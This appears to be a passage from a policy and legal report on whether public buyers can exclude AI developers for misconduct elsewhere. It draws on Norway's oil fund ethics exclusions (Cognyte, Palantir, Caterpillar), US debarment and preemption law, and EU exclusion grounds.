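The Council relied on public sources and letters it exchanged with the company over almost a year. It cited no court judgment against Cognyte or Verint, and the sources were of uneven strength. Meta had investigated activity on its own platforms and named Cognyte directly, and Amnesty had documents about payments. The claims about sales to Azerbaijan, Indonesia and Bahrain rested largely on the 2018 *Haaretz* article. Human Rights Watch and others had documented abuses in those countries, but that doesn't establish who sold the equipment. The number of countries covered by the accusations helped persuade the Council. Whether a public buyer could act on similar evidence depends on the standard of proof the buyer must meet.

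To hold Cognyte answerable for what states had done, the Council first had to connect the company with Verint's record. Cognyte had taken over Verint's whole surveillance business, including its staff and customers, and reported that about 90 per cent of its revenue came from existing customers. The Council therefore treated it as the same business under a new name.

The company's connection to the abuses was harder to establish. The Council required a link between the company's operations and the violations, and the company must have either actively contributed to them or known about them and done nothing to prevent them. Cognyte tailored its software to each customer and provided training and maintenance. Some of these customers were so notorious that the company must have known their reputation, and spying on opponents and minorities was a foreseeable use of the product. The Council took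 no position on whether the states themselves had broken the law. Its wording is loose at one point, describing customers as "accused" of grave abuses in the summary but "guilty" of them in the assessment. The weaker claim, that Cognyte knew about serious accusations and kept selling, is enough for the argument.

Cognyte replied that it respected human rights, sold its products for lawful purposes, and couldn't fully rule out misuse. It added that its software protects people by preventing crime and terrorism. The Council accepted that a product can prevent crime and still enable abuse. It mainly wanted to know how Cognyte would avoid such cases in future, but got only "superficial answers". The company said it could not comment on specific allegations, and in its annual report it discussed human rights mainly as a threat to its reputation. The bank excluded Cognyte in December 2022, six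 months after the recommendation (Euronews, 2022). Chief Investment Officer's *Norway’s Pension Fund Global Excludes 3 Firms Over Human Rights Violations* adds that the bank first considered other measures and found them unsuitable.

Most AI developers are less closely connected to their customers' abuses than Cognyte was. A company that sells everyone the same access to a general model may not know what a police force does with it. The connection is closer if the company adapts the model for that force, trains the officers, or renews the contract after reports of abuse. Because this can vary by customer, a buyer would have to examine the developer's deal with the customer in question, not just its product.

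### Storebrand and Palantir

Private investors make similar judgements with less procedure. In October 2024 Storebrand Asset Management, one of the largest investors in the Nordic countries, sold its shares in Palantir, an American data company. The holding was worth about $24 million, according to CTech's *Palantir’s Israel contracts prompt $24M Storebrand divestment over rights concerns*. Spezzati and Fouche's *Thiel’s Palantir dumped by Norwegian investor over work for Israel* reports that Storebrand divested because Palantir sold products and services to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territories. Storebrand thought these included AI-based predictive policing systems that supported the surveillance of Palestinians, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Investor Dumps Palantir Over AI Surveillance*.

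As in Cognyte's case, the alleged harm came from a state's use of the company's technology, and the company had not engaged with the questions. In Reuters' *Thiel's Palantir dumped by Norwegian investor over work for Israel*, Storebrand says that Palantir did not answer its requests. Palantir has replied to critics on other occasions, and Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* collects several of its responses, including one from 2025 to allegations of complicity in war crimes in Gaza. Storebrand was also concerned that owning the shares might put it at risk of violating international humanitarian law, a concern that the Council's test did not include.

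Palantir was not on the Oil Fund's exclusion list at the end of 2025. This doesn't mean the Council had cleared it, because the Council published its reasoning only when the bank announced a decision.

### Caterpillar and the largest companies

The fund's holding in Caterpillar, the American manufacturer of construction machinery, was 24.4 billion kroner, about 300 times its holding in Cognyte. In July 2025 the Council recommended excluding Caterpillar because the Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully on a wide scale. Caterpillar delivered the machines through the American authorities, and they were modified for the military before being used this way. The Council's reasoning was much the same as for Cognyte. A state was misusing the product, the company had done nothing to prevent it, and deliveries were about to resume.

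The recommendation reached the bank during a summer of controversy. In August 2025 the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). On 25 August the fund announced that it had excluded Caterpillar and five Israeli companies. The American government objected strongly. Norway held an election soon afterwards, and a little over a month later the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, announced a review of the ethical rules.

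According to Tollersrud, Stoltenberg saw an imminent danger that the argument used against Caterpillar would also force the fund to exclude a large American technology company. He argued that exclusions of that size would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund, which spreads its money across the whole market. The review's mandate made the same point about the world's largest companies. A Norwegian government white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), added the risk that others would see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

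Parliament asked for the review on 4 November 2025. Three days later, the government appointed a commission under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, and brought in temporary rules, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The ministry's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep every criterion but bar the bank from excluding any more companies or placing them under observation. The Council may only inform the bank about companies that meet the criteria. The bank may then talk to them, vote its shares or sell within its ordinary investment mandate. The Council can still recommend readmitting a company, and it publishes only those recommendations. It published eight of the 19 recommendations it made in 2025.

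The Council's chair agreed that geopolitical changes justified a review, and Stoltenberg had a fair point that a fund designed to own the whole market can't lose many of its largest companies without becoming a different kind of fund. But the criteria had always applied regardless of a company's size, and the Council had applied them consistently. Suspending them when they threatened the biggest holdings meant that a small software company stayed excluded while a very large one with similar customers would not face the same procedure. Cecilie Hellestveit, a specialist in humanitarian law, resigned from the Council over the suspension. In *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026), she argues that the suspension took away Norway's power to promote ethical investment.

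### The Gjedrem commission

The commission delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management*, on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the commission's members is a professor, sets out the main proposals. When the Council finds a risk of serious wrongdoing, the bank should generally try engagement first and exclude the company only if that fails. The Council would remain independent and keep assessing companies, but it would no longer recommend what to do about them, leaving that decision to the bank. The commission also wants to readmit makers of nuclear weapons from allied states that may lawfully hold them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

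Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports a further change that would allow financial considerations to sometimes outweigh ethical ones. This would alter the system more than the new division of labour would, because under the old guidelines the Council's judgement was independent of financial and political considerations. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that the change would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

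Under the proposals, the public would still learn which companies the bank excludes and why, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the bank would stay private. If the bank decided to keep a company that the Council considered an unacceptable risk, outsiders would probably not find out. Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the *Financial Times*, told Norwegian readers that weakening the Council invites domestic and foreign interests to press the authorities harder. His argument is persuasive, because a finance minister under pressure from an ally can point to an independent body's advice only if that advice is public.

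Others welcomed the report. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party says the fund exists to secure Norwegians' welfare and shouldn't be an instrument of foreign policy (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, while the Socialist Left and the Greens attacked it, mainly over nuclear weapons. The government will hold a public consultation before making its own proposal to parliament.

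More than a decade ago, an expert report led by the economist Elroy Dimson proposed moving the Council's work into the central bank, which manages the fund, IPE reported. The government agreed, but members of its own parties joined the opposition in parliament to keep the Council separate, according to Norway's News in English. The Gjedrem commission would keep the Council outside the bank but remove its say over the remedy.

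### Engagement compared with exclusion

The case for engagement is that an investor can keep questioning a company and voting only while it owns shares. The Council's best example concerns two companies in partnership with a state-owned telecoms operator in Myanmar, where the government's surveillance of the network could enable serious abuses. The bank put them under observation in 2023. By the end of 2025 they had reported setting up an organisational and financial barrier between themselves and the state operator, and carrying out regular human rights checks. But they made these changes while exclusion was a real possibility and after discussions with campaign groups. The example therefore supports engagement backed by a threat of exclusion, but is little evidence of how companies respond without that threat.

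Engagement also works only if the company is willing to talk. Cognyte exchanged letters with the Council for a year without addressing the main question. A shareholder with around 1 per cent of the votes has limited power to force an answer, so much depends on how long the bank would wait before concluding that engagement had failed. Exclusion at least ends the fund's connection to the wrongdoing, whatever its financial effect on the company.

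A shareholder has a little influence for as long as it keeps its shares, but a public buyer has the most influence just before it signs, when the developer still wants the contract, and less once the buyer's staff depend on the system. If the health agency wants bidder B to start publishing its incidents, it should ask during the early market talks and write the answer into the contract, rather than promise to raise the matter later.

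### What a public buyer can copy

The distinction between product and conduct criteria also works well for procurement. A buyer can publish a short list of facts that anyone can verify and that rule a bidder out, and use judgement for the rest. For those judgements, it could adapt the Norwegian factors as follows.

| Factor | Points towards refusing | Points towards a milder response |
|---|---|---|
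| Seriousness | Grave or lasting harm, especially to people who can't protect themselves | Limited harm that the developer can put right |
| Closeness | The developer's own service did the harm, or the developer tailored the system for the customer that did | A customer misused a general product without the developer's knowledge |
| Likelihood of repetition | A pattern over several years or products | A single fault that independent tests show is gone |
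| Response | Silence, or general policies in reply to specific questions | Evidence of what has changed, and help for those harmed |

The table suits a buyer that wants to avoid complicity, but it's a poor guide to protection because the Norwegian threshold is too high. A developer that repeatedly leaked customers' files might never come near a serious violation of fundamental ethical norms, but the health agency would still be right to worry about patient records.

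Norway's separation of the investigator from the decider is also worth copying. The bank, unlike the Council, had a financial interest in the companies it judged. An independent authority of the kind Sanchez-Graells proposes could investigate developers as the Council investigated companies, leaving each buyer to decide what the findings mean for its own contract. Norway's costs suggest that this is affordable. The Council's 2025 budget averages about 56,000 kroner for each company it worked on, although most of those cases closed early and a full investigation costs far more.

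A buyer would have to investigate a developer's surveillance sales before the tender, because an investigation that starts when the bids arrive will not finish in time. The Council started writing to Cognyte in July 2021, and the bank made its decision 17 months later, in December 2022. Even the Caterpillar decision, made under intense political pressure, took the bank almost eight weeks after it had the Council's completed recommendation.

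Published reasons help everyone who later applies the rule. Developers can see what distinguishes Toronto-Dominion from Cognyte, and a buyer that treats the next developer differently has to explain why. Stoltenberg could foresee trouble for a technology company because the Council's reasoning on Caterpillar was public and could clearly apply to other companies.

### Where a buyer differs from a fund

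The fund holds thousands of companies and can drop one with little effect on the rest. The health agency will pick one of three bidders, and excluding A could leave it with only B. The fund also never had to ask whether the remaining companies were better than the one it removed, which is the agency's main question.

Having few candidates also helps, because a buyer can put the same questions to every bidder. This removes much of the bias against companies that attract attention or publish their own failures. The Council, by contrast, worked on about 5 per cent of the fund's companies in 2025 and had to choose them largely from news reports.

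When the fund buys shares on a stock exchange, it usually pays another investor and the company receives nothing. A government that buys an AI system pays the supplier, and part of the money normally reaches the developer. The complicity argument is therefore stronger for a buyer than for a shareholder, at least where the contract is worth more than a token sum. Ending the relationship also costs a buyer more. The fund can sell its shares and reinvest the money, but an agency that drops its supplier may have to move its records, retrain its staff and run a new competition.

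Governments buying AI are likely to face the problem Norway had with its largest holdings, because a handful of developers supply most of the models. Conduct criteria may rule out a company that a government's ministries already depend on. If the government wants an exception, it should write it into the rule at the start, name who may grant it, and require published reasons each time. Norway had a version of this in 2025, when the bank could publicly decline the Council's advice on Rio Tinto without changing the criteria for other companies.

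## Legal power to exclude a supplier in the United States

A United States federal agency's power to exclude a supplier comes mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, whereas Norges Bank's power to exclude a company came from the fund's guidelines. Under the FAR, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, can find that a bidder is not responsible enough for a particular contract. A separate official can suspend or debar a company, which bars it from new contracts across the executive branch.

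The government is rewriting the FAR. The older *Part 9* (2026), which deals with contractors' qualifications, is still the official version, but contracting officers work from the model text, *FAR Overhaul*. The council that maintains the regulation posted model texts, and agencies had 30 days to adopt each one through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the official version, according to the National Law Review. Nearly all agencies did so, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. On 18 September 2026 the council formally proposed a new Part 9 but gave no date for the final rule. The final rule may differ from both versions, because some of the council's proposals go further than the model text, as Wiley notes in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

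The new Part 9 drops a provision that let contracting officers set special standards for bidders when a purchase called for unusual expertise or facilities, as Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk* shows in its comparison of the two versions. An agency could have used the provision to require experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. It can still ask for such testing in its specification or give points for it, but it has lost the clearest basis for making it a standard the company itself must meet.

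### Finding a bidder responsible

An agency may award a contract only to a responsible company. To be responsible, a company needs the money, staff, equipment and organisation to do the work, a satisfactory record of performance, and "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The bidder has to show that it meets these standards, and if the evidence is unclear, the contracting officer must find it nonresponsible.

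A developer's conduct elsewhere fits most naturally under the integrity standard, which isn't limited to government work. The contracting officer may consult publications, the company's other customers, trade associations and other agencies. An officer who learned that a developer had lied to a private hospital about a data leak could consider the lie.

Before awarding a contract above a set value, officers must check a federal database of contractors' performance and integrity, but its records of legal proceedings mainly concern government contracts and grants. Officers should also consider that information about completely different products may be irrelevant. The database would probably not include Randal Reid's wrongful arrest, because no federal contract was involved. An officer would have to find the case in the press.

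Bidders must also have adequate operational controls, including "safety programs" for the goods or services they will supply. A contracting officer could reasonably apply that phrase to an AI developer's testing, though it suits a factory better. The requirement covers only what the company will supply under the contract. If the government's assistant and a consumer app share a model, the requirement covers the developer's testing of that model but not its precautions against misuse of the app's image editor.

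An American health agency could also assess A, the developer of the model that bidder C is offering. Main contractors normally vet their own subcontractors, but a contracting officer may assess a subcontractor directly when that is in the government's interest, for example when the subcontractor will do much of the work. Officers normally assess companies under common ownership separately, but should consider a sister company's integrity if it could affect the bidder.

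A finding of nonresponsibility applies to one contract, and the officer must sign it and state the grounds. If the contract is above the threshold and the problem is performance or integrity, the officer must also enter the finding in the database within three working days, and it normally becomes public 14 days later. Other agencies will see it there, so a single finding can harm the supplier beyond the loss of that contract. If the supplier is a small business, the Small Business Administration can certify that it is competent, and the agency must then award it the contract.

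### Suspension and debarment

Debarment usually lasts up to three years and applies throughout the executive branch. Each agency has a suspending and debarring official who decides whether to impose it. The official needs a cause, and the new Part 9 divides the causes into three groups.

Some grounds for debarment require a conviction or civil judgment. They include fraud in connection with a public contract, bid-rigging, bribery, theft, false statements and tax evasion. They also include any other offence that shows a lack of business honesty and directly affects the company's present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust it as a contractor now. Other grounds require only a preponderance of the evidence. These include serious breaches of a government contract, unfair trade practices, unpaid federal taxes and a knowing failure to report certain crimes or overpayments on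 a contract. The last ground covers any other cause "serious or compelling" enough to cast doubt on the company's present responsibility.

The official first sends the company a notice giving the reasons and the cause. The company has 30 days to reply, and a general denial isn't enough to put the facts in dispute. If it raises a genuine dispute and there has been no conviction or civil judgment, it can appear with a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. If the facts are not in dispute, the official normally has 45 days after the record closes to decide.

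A notice of proposed debarment takes effect at once, so the company is excluded while it contests the accusation. The equivalent rules for federal grants don't exclude a company at this stage. The government defended the difference in the Federal Register as a way to protect taxpayers' money when it is buying something. But a company that depends on federal work can lose weeks or months of new business over an accusation it later disproves.

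Even when there is a cause for debarment, the official doesn't have to debar the company. The official must consider 17 factors, which the government revised in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025). Several of them favour a company that has been candid, as bidder A has. The official should ask whether the company had effective controls before the misconduct, reported it promptly, investigated it fully, shared the results, compensated the victims and disciplined those responsible. Other factors, such as a pattern of wrongdoing or managers who tolerated it, count against a company. Once the agency has established a cause, the company has the burden of showing that it is presently responsible.

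The government may debar a supplier only to protect itself, "not for purposes of punishment". For this reason, an official can shorten a debarment after a real change of ownership or management, and can extend it only if the government still needs protection and there are new facts. Of the three reasons, only protection clearly supports federal debarment. An official who wanted to keep public money away from a wrongdoer, or to push developers into safer habits, would also have to show that the company was a risk to the government.

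Debarment covers all of a company's divisions unless the official limits it. It can extend to affiliates, which are companies that control one another or have the same controlling owner, but only if the official names them and gives them a chance to respond. If Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, for example, misconduct at X could lead to the debarment of xAI, but an official would still need a reason to think that buying from xAI was risky.

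The government doesn't have to cancel a debarred company's existing contracts, but it normally can't extend them or place new orders under the General Services Administration's standing price lists unless the head of an agency gives compelling reasons in writing. A government contractor generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for commercially available off-the-shelf items. A standard software licence might qualify for this exception, so a reseller could perhaps go on supplying a debarred developer's model. Hosted access to a model is closer to a service, so the exception is less likely to cover it.

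Suspension temporarily excludes a supplier while an investigation or court case is under way. It takes effect immediately and requires only adequate evidence, which an indictment provides. It must end after 12 months if no legal proceedings have started, unless a prosecutor requests a six-month extension.

### Which AI conduct could count

A developer's own criminal conviction is the simplest case. Guilty pleas count as convictions, and so do some deals that avoid a trial. If a corporation reports a federal felony conviction, an agency can't award it a contract until a debarring official has considered the matter and decided that exclusion isn't necessary. The felony can be on any subject, so this is a rare rule that requires federal buyers to consider conduct far removed from the purchase. Toronto-Dominion's American subsidiary would have faced this review if it had bid soon after its guilty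 plea. The official could have weighed the new staff and safeguards that led Norway's Council on Ethics to recommend observation.

Officials can attribute the misconduct of directors, employees and other associates to a company, but the rules don't list customers. If a user commits a crime with a chatbot, officials could exclude the developer only if it had done something wrong itself.

Civil judgments include settlements that create liability, but only judgments on certain subjects support debarment. A judgment that a developer lied to customers about its safety tests would be a good basis because it concerns honesty. A judgment that the developer designed a chatbot carelessly probably wouldn't be enough, even if the carelessness did more harm than the lie. To act on it, an official would have to use the catch-all and explain why the carelessness threatened government contracts.

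A regulator's finding can be useful evidence, though it is not a conviction or a civil judgment. For a suspension, official findings by federal, state or local bodies are adequate evidence in themselves, but those by foreign regulators are not. If Ofcom found that X had broken British law over the Grok images, an American official could look at the underlying facts but couldn't rely on the finding alone. Whether the finding is domestic or foreign, the facts would also have to amount to one of the causes for suspension or debarment.

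A weak safety framework, the developer's policies for testing and controlling dangerous models, may break no law, so only the catch-all ground for debarment could apply. The best argument for using it is that a developer that takes reckless risks with its most capable models can't be trusted to protect the government's systems either. That might persuade an official if the developer had ignored a known fault in the model that agencies use. Without such a link, the argument would let officials debar companies for almost any business practice they considered unwise. Low standards across an industry are better addressed by legislation, because debarment is meant to deal with the risk a particular company poses to the government.

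Agencies can create a much clearer basis for debarment by putting safety duties in their contracts. The General Services Administration's new AI clause, for example, requires contractors to report weakened safeguards. A contractor that deliberately hid such a change would be breaching its contract, which can be a cause for debarment if the breach is serious enough. A developer that had never promised anything about its safeguards would be much harder to debar for weakening them.

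### Why an informal blacklist is unlawful

A department that distrusts a developer but has no cause for debarment, or does not want to spend months building a case, could tell its contracting officers to stop buying from the company. Lawyers call this de facto debarment, and it is unlawful even if the department's worries are sound. The new Part 9 allows agencies to debar "only for the causes and in accordance with the procedures" it sets out. Such an instruction has the same effect as debarment but gives the company no notice, stated cause, chance to reply or end date.

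Courts developed much of this protection before the present rules existed. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency couldn't bar a company from its contracts without proper standards, notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), military buyers had found a dairy supplier nonresponsible on integrity grounds without telling it about the accusations. The same court held that the constitutional right to due process entitled the company to notice and a chance to respond, because such charges could cut it off from government work.

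Not every refusal is suspect. An officer who asks bidder B about its safety testing, considers the answers and finds it nonresponsible for a hospital contract has made a decision about that contract. Another officer could reach the same view independently. The refusals begin to look like a blacklist if an official announces that the agency won't deal with B, or if officers keep rejecting it on the same grounds without considering what has changed. If B sued successfully, it would usually win a fair process rather than the contract.

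Congress has more freedom to exclude suppliers. It has barred agencies from contracting with certain companies that moved their legal home abroad, and from most contracts with universities that obstruct military recruiting on campus. Neither rule depends on how well the supplier would do the work. Congress could similarly make a published safety framework a condition of federal AI contracts, within constitutional limits such as free speech protections. Congress has also created separate powers over supply-chain risk, and agencies will find most of the rules for using them in another part of the FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026).

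### When buying becomes regulation

Companies have also challenged conditions on public contracts as regulation in disguise. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986). Wisconsin kept a list of companies that courts had found to have violated the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, in three separate cases within five years. State agencies could not buy from a listed company for three years. In 1982 the state listed Gould Inc. after four labour orders against its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould had already sold all of them. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

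The Court unanimously struck down the law. Congress had given a federal board the job of enforcing the labour act, and Wisconsin had added its own punishment. The state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money, as any customer may, but it conceded that the law's purpose was to deter violations. The justices found the scheme "tantamount to regulation". They also worried that other states would copy it, since at least four already had similar laws, and that each addition would weaken the board's control. They left room for spending policies that affect labour relations only marginally or respond to a state's real needs as a buyer.

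Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court considered such a need in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up the harbour, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and would not excuse delays caused by labour disputes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the building unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike, and every successful bidder had to accept the agreement. Non-union contractors sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously because the agency was acting as the owner of a project and wanted it finished on time.

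The Court illustrated the difference with a taxi company. Los Angeles could not make the company settle a strike before renewing its operating licence. But if the city had been buying taxi rides for its staff and the strike had interrupted them, it might have been free to warn the company that it would hire someone else. The Court distinguished Wisconsin's law because it concerned conduct unrelated to a company's work for the state and was meant to deter that conduct. This creates a difficulty for judging suppliers by their conduct elsewhere, since the lack of connection with the contract is part of what made Wisconsin's law look like regulation.

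*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) applied similar reasoning to a presidential order. Bill Clinton had ordered agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers, which federal labour law allows. The administration argued that these employers were less reliable suppliers. The appeals court in Washington struck down the order. It covered all contracts above $100,000, and the court thought that such a broad rule set labour policy for much of the economy, regardless of its effect on efficiency.

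The scope of a condition also mattered in later cases. The Department of Justice's *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh Opposition* comes from a challenge to George W. Bush's order barring agencies from requiring or forbidding union agreements on federally funded construction. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order, which did not apply to contractors' other projects. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, likewise approved New York City's labour agreements for its own construction work because it could not distinguish them from the one in Boston.

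*Reich* would be a serious obstacle to a presidential order on AI safety only if the order conflicted with a federal statute. Even without a conflict, the president would need authority for the order, usually from the Procurement Act, which allows policies that promote economical and efficient purchasing. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Atlanta found that this Act probably didn't allow Joe Biden to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. An order about models that a developer never sells to the government could fail for the same reason.

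### What a state can require of AI developers

States buy under their own procurement laws, so a state legislature can authorise grounds for exclusion that the FAR doesn't contain, provided they comply with federal law. The Constitution's Commerce Clause, which stops states from burdening interstate trade, usually leaves them considerable freedom when they act as buyers or sellers. But in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices objected when Alaska tried to make buyers of its timber process the wood within the state, because they thought Alaska was trying to control what happened after the sale. A condition on how a developer treats its other customers would be open to a similar objection. A condition on its dealings abroad would also raise foreign policy problems, as a Massachusetts law on Burma did.

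The larger question is whether federal opposition to state AI rules would also defeat a state's purchasing conditions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of those laws, but not the ones on states' own procurement and use of AI. An executive order doesn't displace state law by itself. *Gould* rested on a federal statute and what Congress meant it to do, so the case would not help a developer much unless a federal statute displaced state rules on AI safety.

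If Congress passes such a statute, an exception for procurement could protect state conditions, though perhaps not every condition that a state calls procurement. Without an exception, courts would probably ask whether the state was acting as a buyer or a regulator. OnLabor's *Notable Decision Michigan Building and Trades Council v. Snyder* explains that in labour law, federal pre-emption (the displacement of state law) applies only when the state acts as a regulator.

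Suppose a state requires anyone selling an AI assistant to its hospitals to provide safety tests of the model it will deliver, and to report and fix serious faults in that model, including faults that first appear in another customer's service. The condition covers conduct elsewhere only because the hospitals will use the same model. A court could compare it to the no-strike promise in Boston, which protected a particular project from a particular danger.

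Now suppose the state bans its agencies from buying anything, for three years, from a developer that doesn't have a state-approved safety framework for every model it makes. This ban looks much more like Wisconsin's list. It would apply even to a purchase of office software, cover models the state never uses, and impose the same penalty however small the risk to the buyer. A ban on developers that had broken the state's own AI safety law would be just as vulnerable if Congress had displaced that law, because the ban would be another way of enforcing it.

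Careful drafting can limit a condition to the model the state is buying, allow for individual circumstances and record why the state needs it. But drafting can't turn a policy meant to influence developers into one meant to protect the state. Wisconsin lost partly because nobody could identify a credible purpose other than deterrence. A governor who announces that a purchasing rule will force the whole industry to change gives developers the evidence they need to challenge it, even if the rule would also have made the state's hospitals safer.

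## Legal power to exclude a supplier in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European and British buyers can exclude a supplier for professional misconduct, a named ground that covers a company's private business as well as its public contracts and doesn't require a criminal conviction. A buyer can apply it to a single tender without opening a debarment case, but has to examine each company separately and give it a chance to show that it has changed. American officials who worry about how a developer treats its other customers usually have to rely on a catch-all ground instead.

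### The grounds in European Union law

The EU's grounds for excluding a supplier are in Article 57 (*Exclusion grounds*) of Directive 2014/24, the main EU law on public purchasing. Member states write the directive into their national law. Sanchez-Graells classes the grounds as mandatory, hybrid or discretionary.

A buyer must exclude a company if the company, one of its directors, or anyone else with power to control it has a final conviction for taking part in a criminal organisation, corruption, fraud against the EU's finances, terrorist offences, money laundering, or child labour and other human trafficking. This rule could apply to an AI developer that bribed an official, but is unlikely to apply to one that released a dangerous model. Even a conviction for making child sexual abuse images would not require exclusion, because that offence is not on the list.

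A buyer must exclude a company for unpaid tax or social security contributions if a final ruling has established the debt, and may exclude it if other evidence shows the debt. The buyer can no longer exclude it on this ground once the company has paid or made a binding agreement to pay.

Article 57 lists nine more grounds on which a buyer may exclude a supplier, although a member state can make them compulsory. Several of these, such as insolvency and conflicts of interest, have little to do with conduct elsewhere. Another covers serious failures on an earlier public contract that led the customer to end it early or claim damages, so it would not cover a developer whose assistant failed a private hospital.

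A buyer may also exclude a company for breaking environmental, social or labour obligations, including those in the main international conventions against forced labour and child labour. This could matter for developers that pay low wages to people abroad to label training data. But this ground for exclusion is tied to a duty that concerns the performance of public contracts, so a buyer that objected to working conditions elsewhere in a developer's business would be legally safer treating them as professional misconduct.

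Two other grounds cover misleading the buyer. A buyer can exclude a company that seriously misrepresents or withholds the information needed to check for exclusion grounds, or that negligently gives misleading information that could influence the decision. If the health agency asks about serious incidents as part of those checks and bidder B lies about them, the agency can exclude B for the lie, however minor the incidents were.

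Buyers can't add their own grounds for excluding a company as unreliable. A city that wanted to exclude every developer without a published safety framework would have to show that lacking one falls under a listed ground, or use a milder condition. However, exclusion grounds concern the company itself, so they don't need the link to the contract's subject matter that European law requires of award criteria and contract conditions.

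### Why each buyer has to judge for itself

The ground for exclusion that best fits a developer's conduct elsewhere is "grave professional misconduct, which renders its integrity questionable". The directive doesn't define the term, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted it case by case.

In *Forposta* (2012), the Court considered a Polish law that required buyers to exclude a company automatically if they had ended an earlier contract with it because the company was at fault, and the unfinished part was worth at least 5 per cent of the total. The Court ruled that professional misconduct covers all wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility, so a breach of contract can qualify. But to be grave, the conduct must normally involve intent or fairly serious negligence. A buyer has to examine what happened to establish that, so the automatic rule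 was unlawful. The case concerned an older directive with similar wording.

A public buyer can also decide for itself whether to exclude a supplier while a lawsuit over the supplier's past conduct is pending. In *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019), Naples had ended a school catering contract after an outbreak of food poisoning, and the caterer challenged the termination in court. Under Italian law, that challenge prevented the city from counting the episode against the caterer in the next tender. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that this rule deprived the city of a judgement it was entitled to make.

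*Infraestruturas de Portugal* (2023) concerned a company that won a contract for railway sleepers after the Portuguese competition authority had fined it. The Court ruled that a country can't leave the exclusion decision to its competition authority alone, or limit buyers to considering collusion in the tender at hand. The buyer has to assess the company's reliability and give its reasons.

These rulings limit what an independent authority of the kind Sanchez-Graells proposes could do in the EU. It could investigate developers and publish its findings, which would save buyers a great deal of work, but a buyer that just copied those findings would fail in its duty to make its own assessment. Even a small council would have to explain why a finding about a developer's consumer app made the developer an unreliable supplier to it.

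The standard of proof the buyer must meet also depends on the ground for exclusion. For collusion it needs only "sufficiently plausible indications", while for professional misconduct it must demonstrate the company's guilt by appropriate means. An open inquiry by a regulator, such as the one into bidder B, doesn't demonstrate guilt. If documents from the inquiry showed that B had hidden a fault from its customers, the agency could rely on those documents without waiting for the regulator to finish.

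### Whether fines and poor safety testing count

The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, give as examples violations of environmental or social obligations, competition rules and intellectual property rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes them in *Delta*, a Romanian case. The intellectual property example could matter to developers that train models on copyrighted books and pictures without permission.

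The passage only gives examples, so it could cover data protection breaches even though it doesn't mention them. Illegal handling of personal data affects the credibility of a company that wants to process patients' records. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may impose fines under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, only for intentional or negligent breaches. A fine therefore establishes intent or negligence, which is part of the *Forposta* test, but the buyer still has to judge how serious the breach was.

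Under Article 57, a buyer can hold misconduct against a company for at most three years from the "relevant event". In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), a case about a German rail cartel, the Court counted from the competition authority's decision rather than from the end of the cartel. The French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, the company linked to Randal Reid's wrongful arrest, €20 million in October 2022 over its database of faces, and the Dutch authority announced a €30.5 million fine over the same database in September 2024. If the same approach applies to privacy fines, a buyer in December 2026 could still rely on the Dutch fine but not the French one.

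A penalty under the AI Act would probably work much the same way. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The buyer would then have to consider which rule the provider broke. Skipping required tests for dangerous abilities or concealing a serious incident gives buyers good reason to doubt a developer's integrity, but submitting technical documents a month late probably doesn't.

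Poor safety testing that breaks no law is much harder to treat as misconduct. The AI Act's strictest testing duties apply only to the most capable models, so many developers can lawfully do very little testing. Testing less than one's competitors isn't wrongful in itself, and a buyer that called it misconduct would be setting a standard after the fact. The buyer would have a better case if the developer had advertised tests it never ran, or released a model despite knowing of a fault likely to hurt people.

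### Self-cleaning

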